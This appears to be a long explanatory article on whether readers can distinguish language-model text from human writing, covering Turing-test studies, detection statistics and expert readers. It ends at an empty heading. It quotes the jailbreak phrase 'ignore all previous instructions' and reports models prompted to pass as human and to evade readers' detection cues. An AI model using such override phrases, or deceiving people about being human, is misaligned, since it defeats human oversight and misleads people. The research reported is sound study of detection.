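# Can language-model text be told from human writing, and what does the answer mean for evaluation?

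## What does it mean to call a model's writing indistinguishable from a person's?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word, which enables it to write. Since OpenAI presented its model GPT-3 in 2020, researchers have repeatedly reported that readers could not tell model text from a person's. Researchers had long scored programs that summarise, translate or answer questions against a human reference, an answer written by a person and assumed to be better than the program's. Once a program writes as well as the person, or seems to, this comparison no longer measures much. But "indistinguishable" covers several different claims, and people who use the word often switch between them. Separating these claims takes some background on how the programs work and a little probability.

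### How a language model writes

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. After "The meeting starts at" it might give "nine" 20%, "noon" 12% and "purple" almost nothing. The model draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it has a whole article. In training, engineers run the model over existing text and adjust its internal numbers (GPT-3 has 175 billion) so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. People wrote most of that text, so a perfectly trained model would produce text with the same statistics as theirs. Because training aims at resemblance to human text, OpenAI's researchers thought it worth asking whether readers could tell the two apart.

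A model with only this training is a base model. It only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question, whereas a person would take the question as a request. When OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 the opening sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and added invented replies. On its information page for *davinci-002*, a later base model, OpenAI warns that such models "are not trained with instruction following". In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the GPT-3 base model gave far fewer usable answers on most of their tests once they removed the word "Answer" from the end of the question.

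Instruction tuning is further training that makes a model do what a user asks. OpenAI (2022) described how it did this for ChatGPT in the post that launched the chatbot. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. The trainers then ranked alternative versions of messages the model had written. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second program that predicts how highly a person would rank an answer, and adjusted the chatbot to produce answers that score well. It repeated this process several times. The ranking stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

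The original training makes a model's text resemble what people typically write, and the ranking stage shifts it towards what people like to read, which can be different. OpenAI said in the same post that ChatGPT was often too wordy and overused certain phrases, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Ye and colleagues, however, credit the ranking stage with making a model's responses more human-like. Both can be right if Ye and colleagues use "human-like" to mean apt in conversation rather than statistically close to human writing.

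### Which models the name GPT-3.5 covers

Much of the early research on this question used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, but the papers label them inconsistently, partly because the name became public late. When ChatGPT appeared, the news site AIwire (2022) noted that OpenAI had not previously announced GPT-3.5, although outside researchers had been using one of its models, text-davinci-002, for months. Papers from 2022 therefore often call that model GPT-3. The companies' own lists also differ. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, puts text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 under "InstructGPT models", next to models from the GPT-3 series, while Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists both as GPT-3.5. The family tree that Ye and colleagues drew up from OpenAI's documentation resolves most of the confusion.

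| Model | Built on | Further training | Series |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | none | none (base model) | GPT-3 |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | human-written examples and top-rated model answers | GPT-3 |
| code-davinci-002 | a descendant of GPT-3, trained on text and code | none (base model) | base of GPT-3.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | same method as text-davinci-001 | GPT-3.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | adds reinforcement learning from human feedback | GPT-3.5 |
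| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | tuning for chat | GPT-3.5 |

It is clearest to use "GPT-3.5" for the instruction-tuned models of 2022 and 2023 (text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo and the first model behind ChatGPT) and "GPT-3" for davinci and text-davinci-001, whatever label a particular paper uses. Two papers on "GPT-3.5" may still have tested models that write rather differently, because text-davinci-003 went through the ranking stage and text-davinci-002 did not. Researchers can't easily check this now, because OpenAI shut down both models on 4 January 2024, so they have only the texts that older studies saved. OpenAI has set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo, which will leave researchers in the same position with that model.

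### From Turing's game to the GPT-3 news test

The idea of testing a machine by whether people can tell it from a person goes back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing found the question of whether machines can think too vague, and wanted to replace it with one that an experiment could answer. He began with a game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman, known to him only as X and Y, to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. They sit apart from him and type their answers so that he can't identify them by voice. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

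Later tests tended to drop two features of Turing's imitation game. The interrogator could ask for anything, from a sonnet to the solution of a chess problem. Turing also judged the machine by comparing how often the interrogator was wrong with the machine and how often he was wrong with the man, not by a fixed pass mark of 50%.

When OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 in 2020, they asked people to judge whether news articles were written by a human or a machine, without any conversation. They took 25 headlines with subtitles from newser.com and had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each, after showing it three real articles as examples. Software picked the outputs by length, so nobody could choose the most convincing ones. About 80 Americans then read a mixture of articles, half real and half generated, and rated each on a five-step scale from "very likely written by a human"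 to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Excluding the "I don't know" answers, readers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A second round with articles of about 500 words also gave 52%. On articles from a deliberately bad model, readers were right 86% of the time.

This result is striking but fairly narrow. The readers had no special practice, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the headlines, so factual errors were among the clues, and a reader with a search engine would probably have done better. Accuracy also varied a good deal between articles. Readers' verdicts were right 61% of the time for the generated article that was easiest to spot, but only 12% of the time for one about a split in the United Methodist Church, so most readers of that article were wrong rather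 than unsure.

### Three claims under one word

Someone who calls a model's text indistinguishable from a person's may mean that readers cannot tell whether a model or a person wrote it, that readers rate it as highly as the person's, or that the two bodies of text are statistically alike, so that no measurement separates them.

Readers can rate human and machine text equally and still tell them apart. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people who knew language models well to judge texts in their native languages, nine languages in all. They identified the source correctly 87.6% of the time on average, but their preferences split about evenly between human and machine texts. The human texts gave more exact names, dates and numbers, while the models' texts were more formulaic and neatly formatted.

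Conversely, readers may be unable to tell human from model writing and still rate the two differently. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, found that untrained readers cited spelling mistakes, formality and clarity as signs of a human author and also as signs of a machine. Suppose a model never misspells a word and people often do. If half the readers take a mistake as proof of a person and half take it as proof of a crude program, their accuracy is 50%. All of them may still rate the tidy text higher, and a spellchecker could correctly sort many of the texts by source.

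Statistical likeness is the hardest of the three to pin down, because it depends on what one measures. If you shuffle the words within each of a thousand human articles, the word frequencies and article lengths stay the same, so the shuffled articles match the originals perfectly on those features. Yet any reader can pick out the shuffled versions, and nobody would rate them highly. Studies of likeness always compare some list of features, and can establish likeness only on that list. In the strictest sense, statistical likeness means that both sources produce every possible text with the same probability. This implies the other two claims, though neither of them implies it, because no judge can then beat guessing, and readers who see only the text will on average rate the two sources the same.

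### Measuring how well a judge does

In a single-text test, the reader sees one text and says whether a person or a model wrote it. In a paired test, the reader sees one of each and says which is which. Accuracy is the share of right answers, and the chance level is the accuracy of someone who answers without reading the texts, which is 50% when half the texts come from each source. If nine texts in ten are human, someone who always answers "human" is right 90% of the time.

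For this reason it helps to split accuracy in two. The true positive rate is the share of model texts that the judge correctly labels as a model's. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the judge wrongly labels as a model's. With equal numbers of both kinds of text,

accuracy = 1/2 + (true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2.

In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, readers caught 34% of the recipes that GPT-3 had written. They also called about a third of all recipes machine-written, so they mislabeled roughly 34% of the human-written ones. Equal rates mean an accuracy of 50%, so the labels carried no information about the source. These readers labeled most recipes human-written, but a suspicious group that labeled 90% of both kinds machine-written would have had the same accuracy.

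Quoting only one of the two rates can mislead. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), people chatted for five minutes with either a person or a program and then said which it was. They took GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3.5, for a human 54% of the time, which on its own suggests they were guessing, but they took real humans for human 67% of the time. That is a true positive rate of 46% and a false positive rate of 33% for detecting GPT-4, so with equal numbers of both their accuracy would be 56.5%. GPT-4 fell short by a comparison like Turing's. GPT-3.5 did much worse in an earlier online version of the game (Jones and Bergen, 2023, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*). It passed as human in 20% of games, about as often as ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s (22%), and far less often than people did (66%).

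A paired test is usually easier for the judge, who can compare the two texts directly and knows that exactly one is human. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy in Arabic and Russian was more than 20 points higher for pairs than for single texts, though the kinds of text also differed.

How well could anyone do on a single text? Suppose the text came from a person or from a model with equal odds, and the judge knows exactly how probable each source makes every possible text. Write H(x) for the probability that the human source produces text x, and M(x) for the model's. The best strategy is to name whichever source makes x more probable, and the judge is then right with probability

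1/2 × Σ max(H(x), M(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them, and each source's probabilities add up to 1, so the expression comes to

1/2 + TV/2, where TV = 1/2 × Σ |H(x) − M(x)|.

The total variation distance (TV) between the two sources is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never produce the same text. It also equals the largest gap, over all properties a text can have, between the two sources' chances of producing a text with that property, which is probably the easier way to think about it.

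Suppose a certain word appears in 10% of model texts and 1% of human texts, and the judge answers "model" if a text contains it and "human" if not. The judge is right about 10% of the model texts and 99% of the human ones, or 54.5% on average. The formula gives the same figure, since a gap of 0.09 adds 0.045 to 0.5. But ten out of every eleven texts that contain the word are the model's, so the judge is right about 91% of those texts. Accuracy also improves with more texts by the same writer. Given a hundred of them, a judge who answers "model" whenever four or more contain the word will be right about 98.7% of the time. The dispute over the limits of detection software is partly about this effect. Pairing doesn't help with this cue, because in most pairs neither text contains the word and the judge has to guess. It does help with cues that vary by degree, such as sentence length, because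 the judge can compare the two texts without knowing what counts as long.

The formula gives the accuracy of the best possible judge, so real readers' accuracy gives only a lower bound. If readers are truly right 52% of the time, TV is at least 0.04 and could be as high as 1. Accuracy well below 50% is also evidence of a difference. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's three-party game as a paired test, and interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. They were right only 27% of the time, so reversing every verdict would have given 73% accuracy. The two kinds of conversation must have differed, even though the interrogators usually misidentified the human.

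GPT-4.5 got that result when it was told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without that instruction, interrogators picked the model as the human in 36% of games. So a measured difference between "the model" and "people" means little unless we know which prompt and which people it refers to. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) similarly criticizes detection research for having no consistent definition of model-generated text and for usually trying to detect only the kind that the most common, direct prompts produce.

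### Why a result near chance does not prove equality

Suppose readers make 100 judgements and get 55 right. The standard error of that share is the square root of 0.55 × 0.45 / 100, or about 0.05, so the usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, runs from about 45% to 65%. That range includes both the 50% accuracy expected from guessing and an accuracy of 60%, which would mean readers have some ability to tell the texts apart. The experiment has therefore failed to find a difference without showing that there is none.

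The same difficulty comes up with real data. In the 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen, undergraduates picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B as the human in 49 of 108 games, or 45%. That is not significantly below 50%, so the model passed the test the researchers had registered in advance. But the 95% interval runs from roughly 36% to 55%, so the interrogators' true accuracy could have been as high as about 64%. Workers recruited online picked the same model in 65% of 139 games. The overall figure of 56% combines two groups that leaned in opposite directions.

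Jones and Bergen acknowledge that passing the test means confirming an absence of difference, and that interrogators who clicked at random would produce the same 50%. To guard against this, they included ELIZA, which interrogators picked as the human in only 23% of games. The deliberately bad model in the GPT-3 test served the same purpose. Such controls rule out careless judges, but they are weak evidence that the judges would notice a small difference, because ELIZA and a deliberately bad model are very easy to spot.

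To support a claim of no difference, researchers must decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then collect enough judgements for the whole confidence interval to fit inside that margin. For a margin of five points on either side of 50%, that takes at least about 400 judgements. The GPT-3 news test does fairly well by this standard, with an interval of 49% to 54%. This rules out any large ability to tell the articles apart, at least among unpractised Americans reading 25 short news items.

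## Can untrained readers tell the difference?

The GPT-3 news test had about 80 readers and one kind of text. The following year Clark and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, which researchers still cite as evidence that people cannot spot machine writing. They recruited 780 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, and paid each $1.25 to judge five passages of a little over 100 words. Each worker read only stories, only local news or only recipes, some written by people and the rest by one model, either GPT-3 or its predecessor GPT-2. The models continued from "Once upon a time" for stories, a headline and first sentence for news, and a title and ingredients for recipes. Workers rated each passage on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated" and explained their choice.

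Workers who read GPT-2's passages were right 57.9% of the time, and those who read GPT-3's were right 49.9% of the time. The drop was largest for stories, from 62% to 48%. The GPT-3 figure rests on 1,950 judgements, so if we treat them as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 52%, well within five points of 50%. It is therefore better evidence that readers were guessing than most results near chance, at least for crowd workers reading 100 words at a time.

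### What the crowd workers looked at

To find out how the workers decided, Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of the explanations from the GPT-3 group. About 47% of the reasons concerned form (spelling, grammar, style or tone), and 25% concerned content. The other 28% were beliefs about what machines can and can't do. One worker thought that AI usually has terrible grammar. Another took a pirate who longed for his wife and son as proof of a human author. Neither belief helped, because GPT-3 rarely makes grammatical mistakes and can write about characters who miss their families. Its errors were more often in the content, such as wrong facts or passages that didn't fit their context. Finding those errors takes slow reading, and workers paid by the piece have a reason to read quickly.

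The workers also agreed with each other about as often as if they had answered at random. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was between 0.00 and 0.05 for GPT-3. This is consistent with their habit of interpreting the same cues in opposite ways, since a shared wrong idea of machine writing would have made them agree.

Clark and colleagues then tried to train 1,170 new workers in a few minutes. One group read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style, and was right 52% of the time. Another practised on three passages, with the right answer and an explanation after each guess, and reached 55%. A third practised on three pairs of passages, each with one human and one machine passage, and reached 53%. Only the second method was better than no training by a statistically significant margin, and only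 when the researchers pooled all three kinds of text. That method also changed how people read, as the share of their reasons that concerned content doubled to 50%. They became more confident too, with about 65% of their answers "definitely" human or "definitely" machine, up from about 50%, while their accuracy rose five points.

Clark and colleagues gave people only three practice passages. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that people did improve with explicit feedback, which corrected their mistaken ideas about the style and readability of machine text. So Clark's experiment mainly counts against quick training, the kind that is practical in an evaluation with crowd workers.

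If crowd workers judge text mostly by its surface features, asking them how human it seems rewards fluency and misses the errors that matter. Clark and colleagues recommended that researchers move away from rating isolated texts for humanlikeness and test whether a text is useful, for example by asking whether generated advice would help the person who asked for it, or by having people write stories with a model's suggestions. They advised researchers who must still use crowd workers to train them with examples, ask for their reasons and publish the instructions.

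### GPT-3.5 on news, comments, abstracts and essays

Many researchers repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, which anyone could use. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, took 48 short news items that newspapers, scientific journals and blogs had posted on social media. Many dated from 2011 to 2014, before machine-written news was common. For each item, they asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to write one on the same topic and of about the same length, roughly 50 words. The 194 participants, aged 18 to 34 and living in the United States, judged the 96 items one at a time and were right 57% of the time. After each item they saw two reader comments side by side, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and picked out the human comment 78% of the time.

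The paired test may explain only part of that 21-point gap, since the kind of text changed too. Signal detection theory, the usual model for such experiments, lets us estimate how much each change contributed. It assumes that every text gives the reader a noisy impression of how machine-like it is, and that accuracy depends on d′, the difference between the average impressions from the two sources, measured in standard deviations. An unbiased reader is right with probability Φ(d′/2) on single texts and Φ(d′/√2) on pairs, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. Accuracy of 57% on single texts corresponds to a d′ of about 0.35, which predicts only about 60% on pairs. Conversely, people who get 78% on pairs of comments should get about 71% on single comments. The model is crude, since it ignores differences between participants, but it suggests that ChatGPT's comments were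 easier to recognise than its news.

Scientific abstracts and student essays drew the most worry, because editors and teachers act on their suspicions. Results vary widely, and many of the studies are small. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which six frequent users of language models judged 100 Reddit posts and scientific abstracts, some of them from GPT-3.5, with accuracies between 41% and 94%. In another test they cite, on HC3, an early collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, accuracies ranged from 48% to 90%. For essays, Chein and colleagues cite a paired test in which high-school teachers chose correctly 70% of the time and their students 62%. Self-reported knowledge of the subject made no difference in either group. Knowing the genre may help more. In another study cited by Chein and colleagues, doctoral students in computer science did much better on scientific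 abstracts than on encyclopedia-style articles for a lay audience.

### Results from 2026

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude in *Can Humans Tell?* that people cannot tell machine text from human text, whichever model wrote it. They collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments from 1,054 participants, who rated fragments on one slider from "machine" to "human" and another from "fake" to "legitimate". The machine fragments came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three small models whose weights anyone can download. Average scores on the machine-human slider were practically the same for human and machine fragments, and no model stood out.

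Their data don't fully support that conclusion. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, since the aim was to compare models with each other. If the judgements split the same way, only about 46 of them concerned a human text, too few to rule out an ability as modest as the 57% that Chein and colleagues measured. The reported counts are also inconsistent, because if every participant had judged at least five fragments, as the paper states, there would be more than 5,000 judgements, which is more than it reports. The finding that the six models hardly differ from each other is better supported, because nearly all the data bear on it.

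A better-balanced experiment had a more moderate result. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, had 214 participants judge 500 texts in ten genres, half written by people and half by language models. After low-quality answers were removed, about 59% of the remaining 7,943 judgements were right, with a sampling uncertainty of about one percentage point either way. The participants clearly did better than guessing, though not by much. Practice during the task brought a negligible improvement of 0.1–0.2%.

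*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognise machine-made text, images or voices. Only two of the 24 estimates of accuracy on text were clearly above 50%, and Ramos concludes that people in general do not do reliably better than chance. But the method would lead to that conclusion for almost any small study, because Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of readers, as though each had judged a single text. In one study, 63 university lecturers read excerpts in the style of German theses and correctly identified 57% of the machine texts and 64% of the human ones. With a sample size of 63, the interval for their average runs from about 48% to 72%, so the study does not count as better than chance.

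The individual results look similar to those from the larger experiments. Sixty trainee teachers had an accuracy of 49.9% on essays in the style of 17-year-olds, 17 readers of medical-school applications got 56% on personal statements, and 20 surgeons got 54% on full-length research papers. Two raters of applications for a physical therapy degree got 97% and 99%, but two people are too few to generalize from. Average accuracy across the studies of academic writing and application statements, weighted by the number of readers, is 58%. Untrained readers seem to have a slight ability to tell the difference, which small studies often cannot detect.

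The review also leaves out part of the evidence. Ramos searched one database, screened the 1,200 most relevant of 22,541 records, and acknowledges that computer science papers may be missing. The 30 studies in the review do not include the experiment in which Wang and colleagues' practised readers reached 87.6% accuracy.

### Cues that readers miss

Accuracy near chance could mean that the texts are alike or that readers are missing the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations in *Beyond pass or fail*. They gave people and models the Strange Stories test, which asks what the characters are thinking in short tales about lies, irony and misunderstanding. Then they showed 3,824 participants pairs of answers, one human and one from a model, and asked some to find the human answer and others the AI's. They also measured a dozen features of each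 answer, such as length, typing errors, repetition and punctuation, and fitted a simple statistical model to guess the source from these features alone.

| | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| d′ of readers looking for the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| d′ of readers looking for the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy of the statistical model | 98.3% | 92.5% |

Readers were right about three-quarters of the time with GPT-4. With GPT-5, they were right about two-thirds of the time when they looked for the AI and a little over half the time when they looked for the human. Identifying one text in a pair also identifies the other, so the difference must come from how people search. The statistical model did only slightly worse with GPT-5 than with GPT-4, which means that most of the differences were still in the text. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and readers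 used that cue correctly. GPT-5's answers were closer to human length, and the remaining cues were mostly denser punctuation, repetition and a lack of typing errors. Readers gave these cues little weight, but GPT-5 used them well as a judge and did far better than the people.

People had trouble telling GPT-5's answers from human ones, though a dozen simple features were enough to show statistical differences between them. Chein and colleagues found something similar with GPT-3.5. The model's news items were more positive in tone than the human ones, but tone had no measurable effect on whether participants recognised them.

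Readers in several experiments also tended to answer "human". In the GPT-3 half of the experiment by Clark and colleagues, about two-thirds of the answers were "human", although only half the texts were. Chein and colleagues' participants recognised 61% of the human news items but only 53% of ChatGPT's. Kalashnikova and colleagues report a slight tendency in the same direction. Clark and colleagues attribute the tendency to low expectations of machines, which fits their finding that workers called fewer texts human after seeing practice passages. Readers may also be used to assuming that a person wrote what they read, since until recently that was nearly always true. In either case the tendency should weaken as people come to expect machine text, and it is already absent from the slider scores of Loth and colleagues.

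Readers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Workers judging GPT-2 and workers judging GPT-3 each chose "definitely" about half the time, although only the GPT-2 group had some ability to tell model text from human writing. Chein and colleagues note the same mismatch in earlier research on faces, videos, artworks and poems.

Some people are better at this than others. Chein and colleagues found that the best tenth of their participants were right more than 70% of the time, and that people who did well on a nonverbal reasoning test tended to be better at spotting machine text. Heavy users of smartphones and social media were more likely to mistake ChatGPT's items for human ones. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, chatbot use was associated with better judgement only when people looked for GPT-5's answer, not when they looked for the human one or when the model was GPT-4. People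 who often use a model for their own writing do far better, so that kind of practice may help.

### How genre and length change the result

Much of the difference in accuracy between studies comes from the kind of text people read. Kalashnikova and colleagues found structured and factual genres easier to judge than more complex ones, and Chein and colleagues' participants did better on general news (60%) than on science news (54%). Presumably people need to know how a kind of text normally sounds before they notice something odd about it. According to the research summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), accuracy was 50–52% in six experiments where 4,600 participants judged self-presentations, the short texts in which people describe themselves to strangers. For poetry it was 46.6%, and readers preferred the machine's poems for rhythm and beauty. But creative writing is not always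 hard to judge, since 576 Hungarian readers in Ramos's review got 66% on stories in their own language.

Longer texts are only sometimes easier for untrained readers to identify. Chein and colleagues found that people recognised ChatGPT's longer items more often than its shorter ones. But readers of GPT-3's news did no better at 500 words than at 200, and the surgeons in Ramos's review scored only 54% on papers of about 2,500 words. Readers scored 78% on the social media comments, which were among the shortest texts in any of these experiments. A longer text gives each cue more chances to appear, which helps readers who know what to look for, but most untrained readers don't. A longer text can also tire readers. In Loth and colleagues' data, accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30, when people increasingly answered "fake".

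### Live conversation

Questioning a writer differs from reading a finished text because the interrogator chooses the subject and can follow up a suspicious answer, while the model can adapt to the interrogator. In the three-party experiment, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games, but each game lasted only five minutes, which critics could consider too short. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, therefore added a version with 15-minute games. In that version, 205 participants played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation.

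OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5, with the same instruction to play a character. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56% and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA in 17%. The 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from about 51% to 67%, so it may not really have outdone the human players. But interrogators plainly could not pick it out reliably, even with the extra time. In the 15-minute games, the number of messages also had no effect on accuracy.

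People did better in the paired tests of written text, where they were usually right more than half the time. The instruction to play a character explains much of the difference. Without it, interrogators in the five-minute games picked GPT-4.5 as the human 36% of the time, LLaMa 38% and GPT-4o 21%, so they were right in 62% to 79% of those games. People did about as well at identifying ChatGPT's comments and GPT-4's answers to the Strange Stories. Untrained people comparing a model directly with a person often notice the model when it writes in its usual manner, but mostly don't when it imitates a particular kind of person.

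Jones and Bergen argue that the need for this instruction doesn't undermine the result, because every program needs some instructions and developers could train the same manner into a model. They concede that models cannot easily work out what would make them seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models succeeded by making mistakes like a person's, not by showing how much they knew. Jones and Bergen suggest that a model can beat real people at seeming human because interrogators choose whichever partner better fits their idea of a person. If so, the result depends partly on what people currently expect of machines and could change quickly as their expectations do.

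The interrogators' methods support this explanation. They made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about the weather or human experience were among the least effective, probably because models have learned from a vast amount of writing about being a person. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few people tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Interrogators were also more accurate when they picked a partner as the human for not knowing something any AI should know. Some picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI.

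Everyone in these games knew that one of the two partners was a machine, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. Ramos's review includes an experiment in which 21 women chatted with a person or an AI. Those who had heard beforehand that their partner might be an AI judged correctly which they were talking to 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few participants, but tests that warn people probably overstate how often they would notice a machine in ordinary life.

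Other researchers have begun to use the saved conversations to test language models as judges. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), a model has to pick out the human in each of 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. Human interrogators might do better than they did in these games. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted which interrogators were right, but Jones and Bergen did not specifically recruit experts or let anyone practise with feedback, and they suggest both for future experiments.

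## Can experienced readers tell, and what do they notice?

Few of the people in those experiments had much practice reading model text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, looked for people with a lot of practice and found five whose majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

### Five freelancers and 300 articles

The researchers took 150 articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic. For each article, a language model wrote a counterpart with the same title and subtitle and roughly the same length. The researchers divided the articles into five batches of 60, each half human and half machine. Freelancers hired online read them one at a time, without titles, so that they wouldn't easily notice two articles on the same story. For each article, they judged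 whether a human or a machine wrote it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted telling passages and explained their judgment in a paragraph. They read 8 to 12 articles an hour and weren't told which answers were right.

GPT-4o wrote half of the articles in the first batch, and humans wrote the other half. Four readers who did not use language models for writing correctly identified 56.7% of the GPT-4o articles, but they also labeled 51.7% of the human articles as machine-written, so their accuracy was 52.5%. Five readers who often used models for writing and editing identified 92.7% of the GPT-4o articles and mislabeled 4.0% of the human ones, for an accuracy of about 94%. (The five individual false positive rates in the paper average 3.3%, not 4.0%.) The readers who did not use models were almost as confident, with an average rating of 4.0 against 4.4 for the frequent users.

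Only the five practised readers continued to the later batches, which the researchers made progressively harder. In the third, a model reworded GPT-4o's articles sentence by sentence. The fourth used o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. For the fifth, the researchers paid the readers to write down the cues they used, compiled these into a guide, and told o1-pro to write articles that someone using the guide would mistake for human writing.

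| Machine articles written by | Average true positive rate | Average false positive rate | Reader 3's true positive rate | Caught by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% | 30 of 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 100% | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-4o, reworded | 94.7% | 4.0% | 93.3% | 30 of 30 |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 16.7% | 29 of 30 |
| o1-pro, using the guide | 74.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 30 of 30 |

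The majority never labeled a human article as a model's. Individual readers were less reliable. Reader 3 did well on the first three batches, then caught only five of o1-pro's 30 articles and none of the 30 it wrote with the guide. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both freely. Reader 2, who had only used ChatGPT and relied heavily on vocabulary, mistook 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch for a model's. Cues learned from one model can evidently mislead a reader who is judging another model's text.

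These failures didn't show up in the majority vote because the five readers looked for different things. Over the last four batches, their individual accuracy averaged about 90%. If each reader is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time, or two or three times in 300 articles. The single error observed is roughly consistent with that.

The way Russell and colleagues found these readers limits what the result can show. Of the first five freelancers they hired, one did well, and that person edited model text daily. They then recruited ten more people with a similar background and gave them five articles that most of the first group had got wrong. Five people passed, and four of those went on to score at least 90% on the whole first batch. Because the first batch was used to select the readers, only the other four batches are fresh tests.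 Six of the ten recruits fell short, although a five-article trial may have excluded some good readers. The experiment shows that some people who often write with language models are excellent judges, but not that such people usually are.

The human articles were also all professionally edited American English. The majority mistook none of the 120 human authors in the fresh batches for a language model, though the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 2.5%. The rate could be quite different for students or people writing in a second language.

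### Nineteen researchers and nine languages

The 19 readers in Wang and colleagues' study were students and postdocs who worked on language models. They averaged 87.6% accuracy across 21 comparisons drawn from 16 datasets, with results ranging from perfect to no better than guessing. They scored 100% on Russian news and on GPT-4o's Italian news, 99.8% on English summaries of peer reviews, and about 80% on Kazakh Wikipedia passages, Russian academic summaries and Vietnamese news summaries.

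The 87.6% average gives every comparison equal weight, whether it involved 100 examples or 1,000. Weighting by the number of examples gives about 84%. The paper also gives two figures for Japanese news, 86.4% and 62%, and the 87.6% average can be reproduced only with the lower one.

The lowest scores were 50.1% on Arabic dialect tweets and 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia introductions. The researchers attribute the Wikipedia result to models training heavily on its text, which lets them reproduce it closely. Tweets give a reader very little evidence. The tweet score isn't directly comparable with the score on the Wikipedia pairs, because models wrote two-thirds of the tweets and always answering "machine" would have been right 67% of the time. The reader correctly identified 43% of the models' tweets and mistook 36% of the human ones for machine text, which would be an accuracy of 53.5% on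 an even mix.

Some of the perfect scores partly reflect how the researchers collected the texts. The models' Italian news articles had their titles between double asterisks, and the reader noticed after only two or three examples. In one Arabic news set, the human articles were single blocks of text while GPT-4o's had paragraphs. Formatting like this would disappear if someone pasted the article into a web page.

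To test how much the prompt mattered, Wang and colleagues asked the readers to write new prompts that addressed the giveaways they had found. Average accuracy then fell to 72.5%, and on one set of Arabic news it fell from 100% to 66%. But the readers found new giveaways, such as the phone number 123456789 in Arabic news and the names "Smith" and "Jones" in Russian summaries.

Readers judged pairs or triplets of texts in every test except those on the Arabic tweets and the Russian summaries, where they judged single texts. Under the signal detection model, a reader who is right on 88% of pairs should be right on about 79% of single texts, so this difference in format seems to explain only part of the 20-point gap mentioned earlier. Only one reader took part in 16 of the 21 comparisons, so a difference between two languages may reflect a difference between the readers.

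### Which text the readers liked

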